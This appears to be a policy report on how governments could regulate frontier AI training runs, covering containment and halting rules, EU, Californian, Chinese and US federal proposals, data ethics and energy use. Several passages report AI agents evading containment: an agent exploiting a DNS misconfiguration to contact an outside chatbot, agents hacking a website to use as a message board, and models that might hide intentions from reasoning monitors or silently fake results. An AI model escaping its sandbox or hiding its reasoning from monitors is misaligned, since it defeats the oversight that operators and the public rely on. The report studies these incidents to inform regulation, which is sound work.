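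OpenAI has since rebuilt its research systems. In November 2026 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. A sandbox limits what the model's programs can access, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to escape. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company did not claim that escape was impossible.

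Isolating a training run from the internet makes some kinds of training harder. For example, a model learning to search the web needs web pages to search, so an isolation rule would have to require stored copies of pages or define a narrow exception.

### When to halt a run, and how fast

A halting rule must specify what stops, what triggers the halt, which person or program acts on the trigger, a time limit and a condition for restarting. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that some of these are hard to decide.

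The August pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

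Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models from producing output in its research clusters if the run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then began the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and kept the largest planned run on hold. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

Under the new monitoring rules that followed, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and refer suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

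The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent training on search tasks found a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used DNS to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. Unless staff had ruled out a real breach within the first half hour, that was about two hours longer than the August rule allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks at two independent layers.

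By November, OpenAI's system automatically paused a job if a model reached the internet. For other alerts, staff can use a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, to stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. Control Room acts on the computers that run inference, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. The delay occurs because these computers briefly store their permission to run before checking it again. If Control Room fails, output also stops.

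In September people took hours to decide, so a 35-second switch would have made little difference by itself. A regulator copying this rule would also need to set a deadline for the decision or list events that stop a job automatically.

Control Room also works by stopping model output. That is enough to halt reinforcement learning, which needs new answers to score. But pretraining doesn't depend on the model producing answers, so a rule for that phase would need to require a switch that stops the software from updating the parameters.

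OpenAI could restart after the September pause once it had found and closed the gap. In August it had set a vaguer condition for its largest run, which had to wait for smaller experiments and more evidence of alignment. A regulator could verify that a company had fixed its DNS settings, but would have to judge whether the evidence of alignment was enough.

Pausing is also expensive and delays the run. Two idle weeks in the illustrative run would waste about 17 million chip-hours, or $34 million. In the same month Anthropic, a competitor, said its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Even if Anthropic was right about its own safeguards,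 a company that pauses voluntarily risks falling behind one that doesn't, which is a good argument for applying the same rule to all companies.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

Employees often get a new model months before customers do. At OpenAI, internal use gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. The company calls this a large change in risk. A rule requiring a review before staff use must define "staff use", because ten researchers testing a model in a sealed environment present a different risk from 1,000 engineers who let it edit production code.

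Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended, partly by replaying records of past coding work and watching what it does. OpenAI also tests how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. For example, a model that writes "I'll fake this result" in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that fakes it silently. A regulator could require minimum scores for both behaviour and ease of monitoring, though it would first have to agree with developers on how to measure them.

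Release brings many more users, some of whom will try to misuse the model. OpenAI runs further safety tests, has outside parties test its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from staff use again. EconoTimes reported that the company had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its safety standards.

The company judges its own work at each review. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A legal requirement would have to specify whether a regulator only receives the company's decision or can also overrule it.

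### What Europe and California already require

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53, which is binding, focuses on catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

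| Stage | Code of Practice | SB 53, for large developers | Does it bind the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Write a safety framework, and confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No. It binds the developer's paperwork |
| During training | Run light tests at chosen points, secure the parameters, and do not continue development if the risk is unacceptable | Describe in the framework how the company secures unreleased parameters | The Code does. SB 53 does so only through the framework |
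| Staff use | Keep assessing risk throughout the model's life | Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state summaries, normally every three months | No. It binds the model's use |
| Release | Complete a full risk assessment and give the AI Office a report on the model | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessments | No. It binds the model and the paperwork |
| Serious incident | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Possibly, if the incident happens during training |

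The Code comes closest to regulating the training run. A signatory must set test points in advance, for example by training compute or stage of development, and may not continue development if it finds the risk unacceptable. But it chooses those points itself and decides what level of risk is acceptable. The Code's security duty also does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

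The deadlines are loose for a developer new to the rules. If it estimated its compute the day before training started, notified the Commission two weeks later and confirmed its framework four weeks after that, the illustrative run would already be about 70% complete.

SB 53 relies mainly on companies' own promises. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, but the law does not itself require testing a partly trained model. A promise to test at every doubling of compute therefore becomes a legal duty, while the law adds little if the company promises only to test "as appropriate". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring companies to adopt and publish such frameworks, so other laws are likely to share this weakness.

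The reporting duties can also leave out near misses that a regulator would want to learn from. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. OpenAI's September incident injured nobody, so California could probably have required a report only if the agent's behaviour counted as that kind of deception. A federal draft of June 2026 dropped the requirement of actual harm but left out the deception cases.

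Companies can keep quiet about incidents they are not legally required to report. In May 2026, OpenAI agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), citing a Reuters report, says company officials learned of this weeks before the public did and did not disclose it. Under OpenAI's newer policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, but the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

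Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets a halting time or requires training to take place offline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, and its separate Preparedness Framework can go beyond them. Much of what OpenAI changed after July 2026 is company policy, and a competitor with weaker controls might still comply with both the Code and SB 53.

### Three bills in Congress

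Three federal proposals would go further, though none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

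| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No general licence, but the government can block a dangerous model | Required before release of an advanced model | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Limits on capability growth | None | None | The regulator can require them |

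Under MONITOR, a developer would need a licence to release a model but could finish the training run without permission. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it, the July version would have allowed the government to suspend development as well as deployment. The November revision added catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). In the same month, California published proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories.

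The SAFE AI Act would have the most direct effect on training. Government evaluators would test models before staff use them and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

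A limit on inputs would be much easier to apply than a limit on capabilities. If CAISI allowed each run up to three times the compute of the last, the run after the illustrative one could use up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which CAISI and the developer could both calculate in advance. With a limit on capabilities, the developer would discover a breach only after testing a model that already exceeded the limit. But a compute cap is easier to get around, because a better algorithm can make a model much more capable with no extra compute.

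All these bills depend on the regulator having enough people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that an earlier federal blueprint's requirement to test models before release would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It added that, because there are about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. This supports SAFE's choice of government evaluators, provided Congress pays for them.

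Timing is SAFE's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. A developer could complete nine consecutive 58-day runs in that time.

### Two thresholds, and an outright ban

A proposal on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, would regulate training runs more directly than any of these bills. It sets two compute thresholds. Government or international inspectors would have to oversee runs above the lower one, called the Frontier threshold. Runs above the higher one, the Horizon threshold, would be banned by default.

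Inspectors would test for dangerous capabilities at several points during training, using a fixed share of the run's compute. A 2% share of the illustrative run would give them 2 × 10^24 FLOP. They could pause training at any time if the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer could appeal. Inspectors would have to have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. Such inspectors might be hard to find, since many people who understand frontier training have worked for one of a handful of companies.

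Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, so that the end of a moratorium would not bring a sudden jump in capabilities. A rise of 0.1% a day, for instance, compounds to about 44% a year. If researchers found a way to train models with less compute, a neutral international board could quickly vote to lower the thresholds. A run above the higher threshold could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board found its safety measures convincing and every government in the agreement consented.

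The proposal also counts the compute used for earlier models that supplied parameters or training data. A student model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of a 10^26 FLOP parent would count as 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which closes the distillation gap in the EU guidelines. This requires a long chain of records, which a developer might be unable to get if it used another company's model to generate its training data.

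The hardest part is deciding what precautions are enough. The proposal refers inspectors to standards for security and other safeguards, but says that most of these standards do not exist yet. Without them, two inspectors could look at the same results and disagree about whether to stop the training run.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, is at the strictest end of the range. According to a November 2026 report in the magazine Reason, it would prohibit AI far more capable than people, prohibit systems that show certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. The precursor traits matter because nobody can tell in advance whether a planned run will produce a superintelligence. A ban therefore needs earlier warning signs, which raises the same measurement problem as milder rules.

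### Do the rules need a test that predicts danger?

There is no agreed way to test a partly trained model for how dangerous the finished one will be. Some abilities emerge only during reinforcement learning, or when the model has tools and hours to work on a task. After its long-running model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour. Critics can reasonably ask what evidence a regulator would use to decide whether to stop a run.

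Several of the conditions require a judgement of how dangerous the model is or will become. Without one, a regulator can't sensibly refuse approval, enforce a limit on capabilities or declare a risk unacceptable. A strict law built on weak tests could lead regulators to stop harmless runs and approve dangerous ones.

Notice, isolation and many halting rules do not require anyone to predict a run's result. A regulator can know that a run is planned without knowing how it will turn out. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training job because its agent had sent questions to a chatbot outside the company, which the rules of the environment did not allow. OpenAI did not need to forecast what the agent might do later.

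This defence has limits, because a halting rule works only if someone notices the event. Irwin reported that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than earlier models and harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. If that fails, a monitor that relies on the reasoning will miss some of the incidents that should stop a run. A model may also gain dangerous knowledge without causing an incident. During pretraining, it could learn enough to help someone make a pathogen and show no sign of it until a person asked.

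Mid-run tests can still help if regulators treat a bad result as stronger evidence than a good one. A model that finds serious software flaws halfway through training has shown that it can do so, but a model that fails may only need more training or a better prompt. A bad result could therefore lead to stricter security, more monitoring or a halt, while a good result should not lead regulators to relax existing precautions. OpenAI acted on early evidence with Astra. On 7 August it decided that the model might have reached the Critical level, and it then extended monitoring to all the model's work with tools. It confirmed the result more than three weeks after that decision.

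## What could an ethical standard for training require?

Ethical conditions mostly concern things that have already happened when training starts: where the developer got its data, what the data contains and how the people who prepared it were treated. In principle, this makes them easier to check than the many safety conditions that depend on predicting what a model will do, but only after someone replaces the word "ethical" with particular duties.

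| Matter | A possible rule | What an inspector could observe | Law that already applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright and consent | Use only lawfully obtained copies, and respect machine-readable refusals | Download logs, licences, crawler settings | EU copyright law and the AI Act; US copyright law |
| Personal data | Have a legal ground for using it, and honour objections before training | Records of objections, filter logs | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); China's Personal Information Protection Law |
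| Illegal content | Compare every image and video with lists of known abuse material | Logs of matches and deletions | Criminal law in most countries |
| Bias | Measure which languages and groups the data represents | Shares of the data, results of tests on the model | The AI Act's data rules for high-risk systems; discrimination law, mostly when someone uses the model |
| Data workers | Pay a minimum wage for all working time, and limit exposure to disturbing material | Payrolls, task logs, subcontracts | Labour law where the worker lives |

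### Copyright and consent

In the EU, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it to analyse it by computer, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. Developers that sign the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice also promise to avoid websites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent infringers, to obey robots.txt (a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit), and not to bypass paywalls.

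An inspector could compare a crawler's log with the robots.txt files in force on the day it visited. A rule would have to name the formats in which a refusal counts. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court held that a photo agency's ban on automated copying, written in ordinary English in its terms of use, was not machine-readable by the technology of 2021. Refusals also protect websites more than works. If a novelist's own site blocks crawlers but a fan has posted the novel elsewhere, a crawler that obeys every robots.txt file can still collect the novel there.

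Developers can respect refusals at a large scale. The Swiss developers of Apertus, a model released in September 2025, trained it on about 15 trillion tokens and excluded sites that had opted out, including pages crawled before the refusal. Requiring permission in advance would be much harder. At 1,000 tokens per document, the illustrative run's 16.7 trillion tokens would come from nearly 17 billion documents, and no developer could ask every owner. Such a rule would therefore limit training to licensed, openly licensed and public-domain material.

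American courts have focused more on how companies obtained their copies and on harm to the market. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books could be fair use, an exception to copyright, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement cost almost 11 times as much as the chip time for the illustrative run, which gives developers a strong reason to check their sources before training.

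In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since a model could flood the market with competing works. In February 2025, another federal judge had rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. A standard could easily require proof of where each copy came from, but not proof that the model won't harm the market for books, because nobody has that evidence before the training run.

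A standard could require developers to prompt a finished model with the openings of protected works and record how often it continues them verbatim. Two European rulings suggest this test. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts produced the lyrics almost word for word. A week earlier, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London had held that an image model was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures. The test measures memorisation well, but a model trained on stolen books can still pass it.

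### What developers have to publish

The AI Act also requires a public summary of the training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out its form. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, has a similar purpose. Its current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, covers generative AI systems that the public in California can use, including those released since 2022. It has no compute threshold, but it exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and those built for national security and offered only to federal bodies.

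| Question | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| How much data? | One of three size bands for each type, such as text or video | The number of data points, which can be a range |
| Which public datasets? | The name of each one that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets of its type | The sources or owners, in a high-level summary |
| Which websites? | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content; for small firms, the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower | No list |
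| Any licensed data? | Yes or no, and the type | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
| Any protected works? | Measures for respecting refusals | Whether the datasets include any |
| Any personal data? | Whether the developer used data from its own users, with other personal data described in general terms | Whether the datasets include any |
| Any synthetic data? | Yes or no, and which models produced it | Whether the developer used it |
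| Pay of data workers? | Nothing | Nothing |

An author could not learn from either document whether a developer used a particular book. The European Commission says the AI Office will not check individual works, and it recommends, but does not require, that developers answer requests about domains missing from the list. The size bands are also wide. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the illustrative run would fall in the same top band as a run with ten times its data. AB 2013's question about protected works is even less informative. Copyright automatically covers almost any recent blog post, so the answer for web data is nearly always yes.

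The list of domain names is the most useful part because a newspaper can search it for its own address and a regulator can search it for known pirate sites. A developer that gathered pages from 20 million domains would have to name 2 million of them.

Both laws apply too late to work as conditions for training. The EU summary is due when the model reaches the market, and California's documentation is due when the public gets access. But developers measure the data for the EU template after filtering it and before training begins, so they already have much of the information by then. A regulator could require a confidential draft of the EU summary before the run.

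Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models in 2025 with brief descriptions, far less detailed than the template calls for. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only five summaries, none of them from a major developer (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that open-source developers were ahead.

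Disclosure had improved by the time the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral were so hard to find that the researchers came across them almost by accident. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has listed Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's video model Veo 3.1 among the models for which the lab could find no summary. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

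xAI sued California shortly before AB 2013 took effect, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. It has since published an EU summary for Grok 4.5. According to Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, the model falls in the largest size band for text, images, audio and video, and xAI used all six kinds of source in the template. This reveals little that a competitor could copy, and also little that a rightsholder could use. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to AB 2013 with short documents that describe broad categories of data.

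Blankvoort and colleagues developed 242 measures for judging whether a summary is clear, complete, consistent, correct, accessible and easy to understand. The AI Office could use a checklist like this to reject a vague summary. An auditor would have to examine the data itself to find out whether a clear summary is true.

### Personal data

Under the GDPR, developers need a legal ground for using personal data. They can't realistically get consent from everyone who appears on the web, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests", which means weighing their purpose against the effect on the people concerned. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court took account of Meta's safeguards, which included a way for users to object.

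A standard could require public notice, a period for objections and a filter for details such as identity numbers. An inspector could then count the objections and check a sample of them against the data.

The deadline matters because objections are much more useful before the run than after it. Deleting a person's posts from a dataset does not remove what a trained model has already learned from them. Researchers are working on ways to make models forget particular data, but the only sure method is to retrain without it. For the illustrative run, that would cost about $139 million in chip time.

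### China's pass rates

China has gone furthest in turning rules about content into numbers. Two standards from its State Administration for Market Regulation took effect in November 2025: *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, and the more detailed *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), or GB/T 45652-2025. They classify "illegal and unhealthy" information into 29 types of risk, which include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, eight named kinds of discrimination, intellectual property infringement and privacy violations.

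| What the assessor checks | Sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
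| Collection records for data the developer gathered itself | At least 1,000 items | Every item has a record |
| Data that someone had refused to let others collect | A further 100 of those items | None |
| Data known to contain personal information | At least 1,000 items or 10% | Consent or another legal ground for every item |
| Handling of intellectual property risks (GB/T 45652) | At least 1,000 items | No major infringement, or a lawful remedy for each case |

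Two inspectors could carry out most of these checks separately and get similar results, which is rare for a rule about content. But the pass rates allow a lot of bad data. A sample of 4,000 can contain 160 failures and still pass, and the same share of the illustrative run's data would be about 670 billion tokens. Using a single rate also means that a call for terrorism counts the same as an insult about somebody's home region.

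The software check can miss the same problems as the developer's filters, because both can use the same keyword lists and classifiers. A developer that tests its data with the classifier it used for filtering will score close to 100%, however much the classifier missed. The manual sample guards against this, and its pass rate may be lower because people notice things software doesn't.

Pass rates don't work for the worst illegal content, because even one image of child sexual abuse is too many. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 entries suspected of linking to such images in LAION-5B, a dataset of links to nearly 6 billion images. A random sample of 4,000 entries would have had about a 0.2% chance of including even one of them. A better rule is to compare every file with lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images and log the matches. This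 also spares inspectors from looking at the images, though it can't detect images that aren't on the lists. The EU template requires only a general description of the developer's measures against illegal content.

The Chinese standards use numbers for other requirements, but not for ethics as such. Under GB/T 45652, developers must use data that conforms to "human values or ethics" when they align a model. The assessor checks whether the company's policy contains this clause and whether its records explain how it chose the data. The assessor doesn't test a sample or apply a pass rate, and a separate check for data that conflicts with human values is optional.

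It is unclear how closely companies follow these standards. A standards seller's catalogue lists *GB/T 45652-2025* as "recommended", though GB/T 45654 is meant to support the filings that public AI services make with the authorities. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, casts doubt on how far companies will heed the standards while rushing to develop new models.

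### Bias in the data

Checking items one by one can't reveal an imbalance across a dataset, though it can find insults. Suppose a dataset contains a million short biographies of surgeons and 95% of them are about men. Even if every biography is accurate and inoffensive, a model trained on them might learn to assume that surgeons are men. A rule on bias therefore has to require checks of the whole dataset or of the model's behaviour.

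The easiest rule would require figures on the languages and regions in the data. The EU template comes close. It requires developers to describe the languages covered, but demographic characteristics only where the information is readily available and relevant. GB/T 45652 requires at least two sources for each type of data, with no source below 1%. A developer could meet this requirement by taking 99% of its text from one website and 1% from another.

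Choosing a target mix of languages is harder than measuring the existing one. Using equal amounts of every language would leave a developer with very little data, because some languages have few texts online. Matching the world's population would give a different mix from matching the expected users. Filters designed for another purpose can also create bias. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that a list of banned words used to clean a popular dataset had disproportionately removed text from and about minority groups.

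For these reasons, a fixed quota would be a poor condition for training. Requiring developers to publish the shares and test the model for unequal treatment is more sensible, and the results would also help companies that build hiring or lending tools on the model.

### The people who label the data

Data workers write example answers, rank a model's responses and mark harmful material so that a filter can learn to recognise it. Many of them work for subcontractors in poorer countries. In January 2023 the magazine TIME reported that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, a contract rate of $12.50 an hour for the work.

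A rule that set only the fee a developer pays its contractor would not have solved this problem, because most of the fee never reached the workers. An enforceable rule would set minimum take-home pay in each country, cover every subcontractor and specify which time counts as work. If a worker earns $5 for an hour of tasks but spends another half hour looking for them, the real wage is $3.33 an hour. The rule could also cap the hours spent on violent or sexual material and require access to counselling. Payrolls and task logs would show whether a contractor complied, and confidential interviews could reveal unpaid work that the logs leave out.

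Cost is a weak objection in frontier training. Paying 1,000 full-time workers $5 an hour more would cost about $10 million a year, or 7% of the cost of chip time in the illustrative run. Access is a bigger obstacle, since an American or European regulator has no automatic right to inspect a contractor's office in Nairobi. The regulator could instead hold the developer responsible, by barring it from using data from contractors that won't open their records.

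Existing rules do little about this. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, protects only people who work through online platforms within the EU. China's standard for labelling, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), requires training and exams for labellers and bars the same person from labelling and reviewing a task. A batch is void if more than 5% of its safety labels fail inspection. These requirements protect the quality of the data, but the standard contains nothing on labellers' pay, hours or health.

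### Outcomes, documents and review boards

An ethical standard for training could set an outcome, such as a wage or a pass rate, or a process, such as keeping records or asking a committee for approval. An outcome standard is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but it needs a measure that people accept. Where no such measure exists, a process standard can still apply, although a company might complete every step without changing anything.

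The usual model for an ethics committee comes from medical and psychological research. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. The board has at least five members, including someone from outside the institution and someone who isn't a scientist. It checks that the researchers will keep risks low, that the benefits justify those risks, and that the researchers will get participants' informed consent.

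These rules don't transfer easily to AI training. The American regulations exempt much research on publicly available information, which would include most text from the web. Under the same regulations, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, but those effects are the main concern with a frontier model. An AI board would need a wider remit and different expertise, and there would be no participants to ask for consent.

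China introduced review boards for AI on a trial basis in April 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, companies and universities whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up a committee or use an outside service centre. The project leader submits the algorithms, data sources, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members then consider human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy, and normally decide within 30 days. They can approve the project, require changes or reject it, and can later suspend or end it.

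Some projects, including models that can influence public opinion, also need a review by government-appointed experts, which can add up to 30 days. The authorities can waive this review if the project already needs a permit or filing that covers ethics. The ministry in charge launched a pilot programme for ethics review in May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review*).

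This is much closer to permission to train than anything in EU or Californian law, because the review comes before the work begins. The follow-up reviews are less suited to training, because the 58-day illustrative run could start and finish before the first one. Committees normally return to a project at least every 12 months, or every six months for projects that need expert review. The six criteria also have no thresholds, and a company's own committee may hesitate to stop the company's most expensive project.

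A board would be most useful for decisions that no formula can settle, such as whether a new source of medical conversations is worth the risk to privacy. It would add little where a clear rule already settles the question, such as whether a developer may use pirated books.

### Is "ethics" too vague or too political?

People disagree about what is ethical, so a company wouldn't know how to comply with a rule that only said training must be ethical. If a regulator could refuse a training run because it was unethical, officials could use that power to favour some companies or impose their own views on what models learn. The meaning of "unethical" might also change after each election.

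China's rules show that this worry is realistic. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the draft of the 2026 measures required committees to confirm that a technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. China's training-data standards list harm to the "national image" as a content risk, alongside the promotion of terrorism. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology. A developer that rebalanced its data to reduce gender bias might satisfy a European regulator but lose an American government contract.

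Defenders of ethical rules can answer that the law already uses broad terms such as "fair use" and "reasonable care", which courts make more precise case by case. They are right, but that process is slow. Anthropic began downloading pirated books in 2021 and the ruling on them came in 2025, while a developer about to start a run needs an answer in weeks.

Another reply is that leaving ethics out of the rules does not make training neutral. Someone still decides which websites to filter out and which answers data workers should prefer, and at present that is the developer. But a government's choices would affect every model trained under its rules, while a developer's affect only its own models, and its customers can go elsewhere.

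The best standard would set specific duties instead of using "ethics" as a legal test. Developers could be required, as a condition of training, to obtain copies lawfully, honour refusals, screen for abuse images and pay workers. People with very different politics can agree on whether a developer has met these duties. On contested matters, such as what a balanced dataset looks like, requiring developers to publish their choices is safer because it leaves the judgement to the public. Disclosure can still be political, since a government decides what to ask about, but it gives officials much less power than a veto.

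### The model's own welfare

Some researchers think a standard might one day have to consider the model's own welfare. Anthropic wrote in *Exploring model welfare* (2025) that there is no scientific consensus on whether current or future AI systems could be conscious or have experiences that deserve consideration. It has said it is highly uncertain about its models' moral status, and has taken some easy precautions, such as letting certain models end persistently abusive conversations.

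Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argued in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that there is no evidence that today's models are conscious and that research on their welfare is premature and dangerous. He expects this research to strengthen users' delusions, create new political divisions and distract from the welfare of people and animals.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, a regulator has no way to measure a model's welfare. A model's own statements are poor evidence, because a developer can train the same model to say that it is content or that it is suffering. An inspector could check that a company had kept the parameters of its retired models, as Anthropic has promised to do for those it has released, but could not tell whether any model was better off as a result. A welfare rule could also conflict with safety rules, for example if it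 treated red-teaming as mistreatment.

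## How is the energy, carbon and water of a training run measured?

A meter can record a training run's electricity use directly, but few developers publish their readings. Most published footprints therefore start from chip-hours:

Energy = chip-hours × power per chip × PUE

The power per chip has to include the chip's share of the server and network around it. The illustrative run uses about 69 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip and a PUE of 1.2:

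- Computing equipment: 69.4 million hours × 1.4 kilowatts = 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh)
- Whole facility: 97 GWh × 1.2 = 117 GWh
- Average draw: 117 GWh ÷ 1,389 hours = 84 megawatts

Counting only the chips would give a much lower figure. An Nvidia H100 draws at most 700 watts, so the chips alone would account for at most 49 GWh. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that in most AI data centres less than half the power reaches the chips.

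Using the maximum power for the whole run overestimates its energy use. Epoch AI assumes that hardware draws about three-quarters of its peak power during training, which would reduce the estimate for the illustrative run to 88 GWh. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) instead measured the power of each chip more than once a second for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They then multiplied by 1.74 to account for other computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. The final runs used about 1.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per chip-hour, compared with 1.68 in the illustrative run, so 1.4 kilowatts is a cautious assumption for chips like these.

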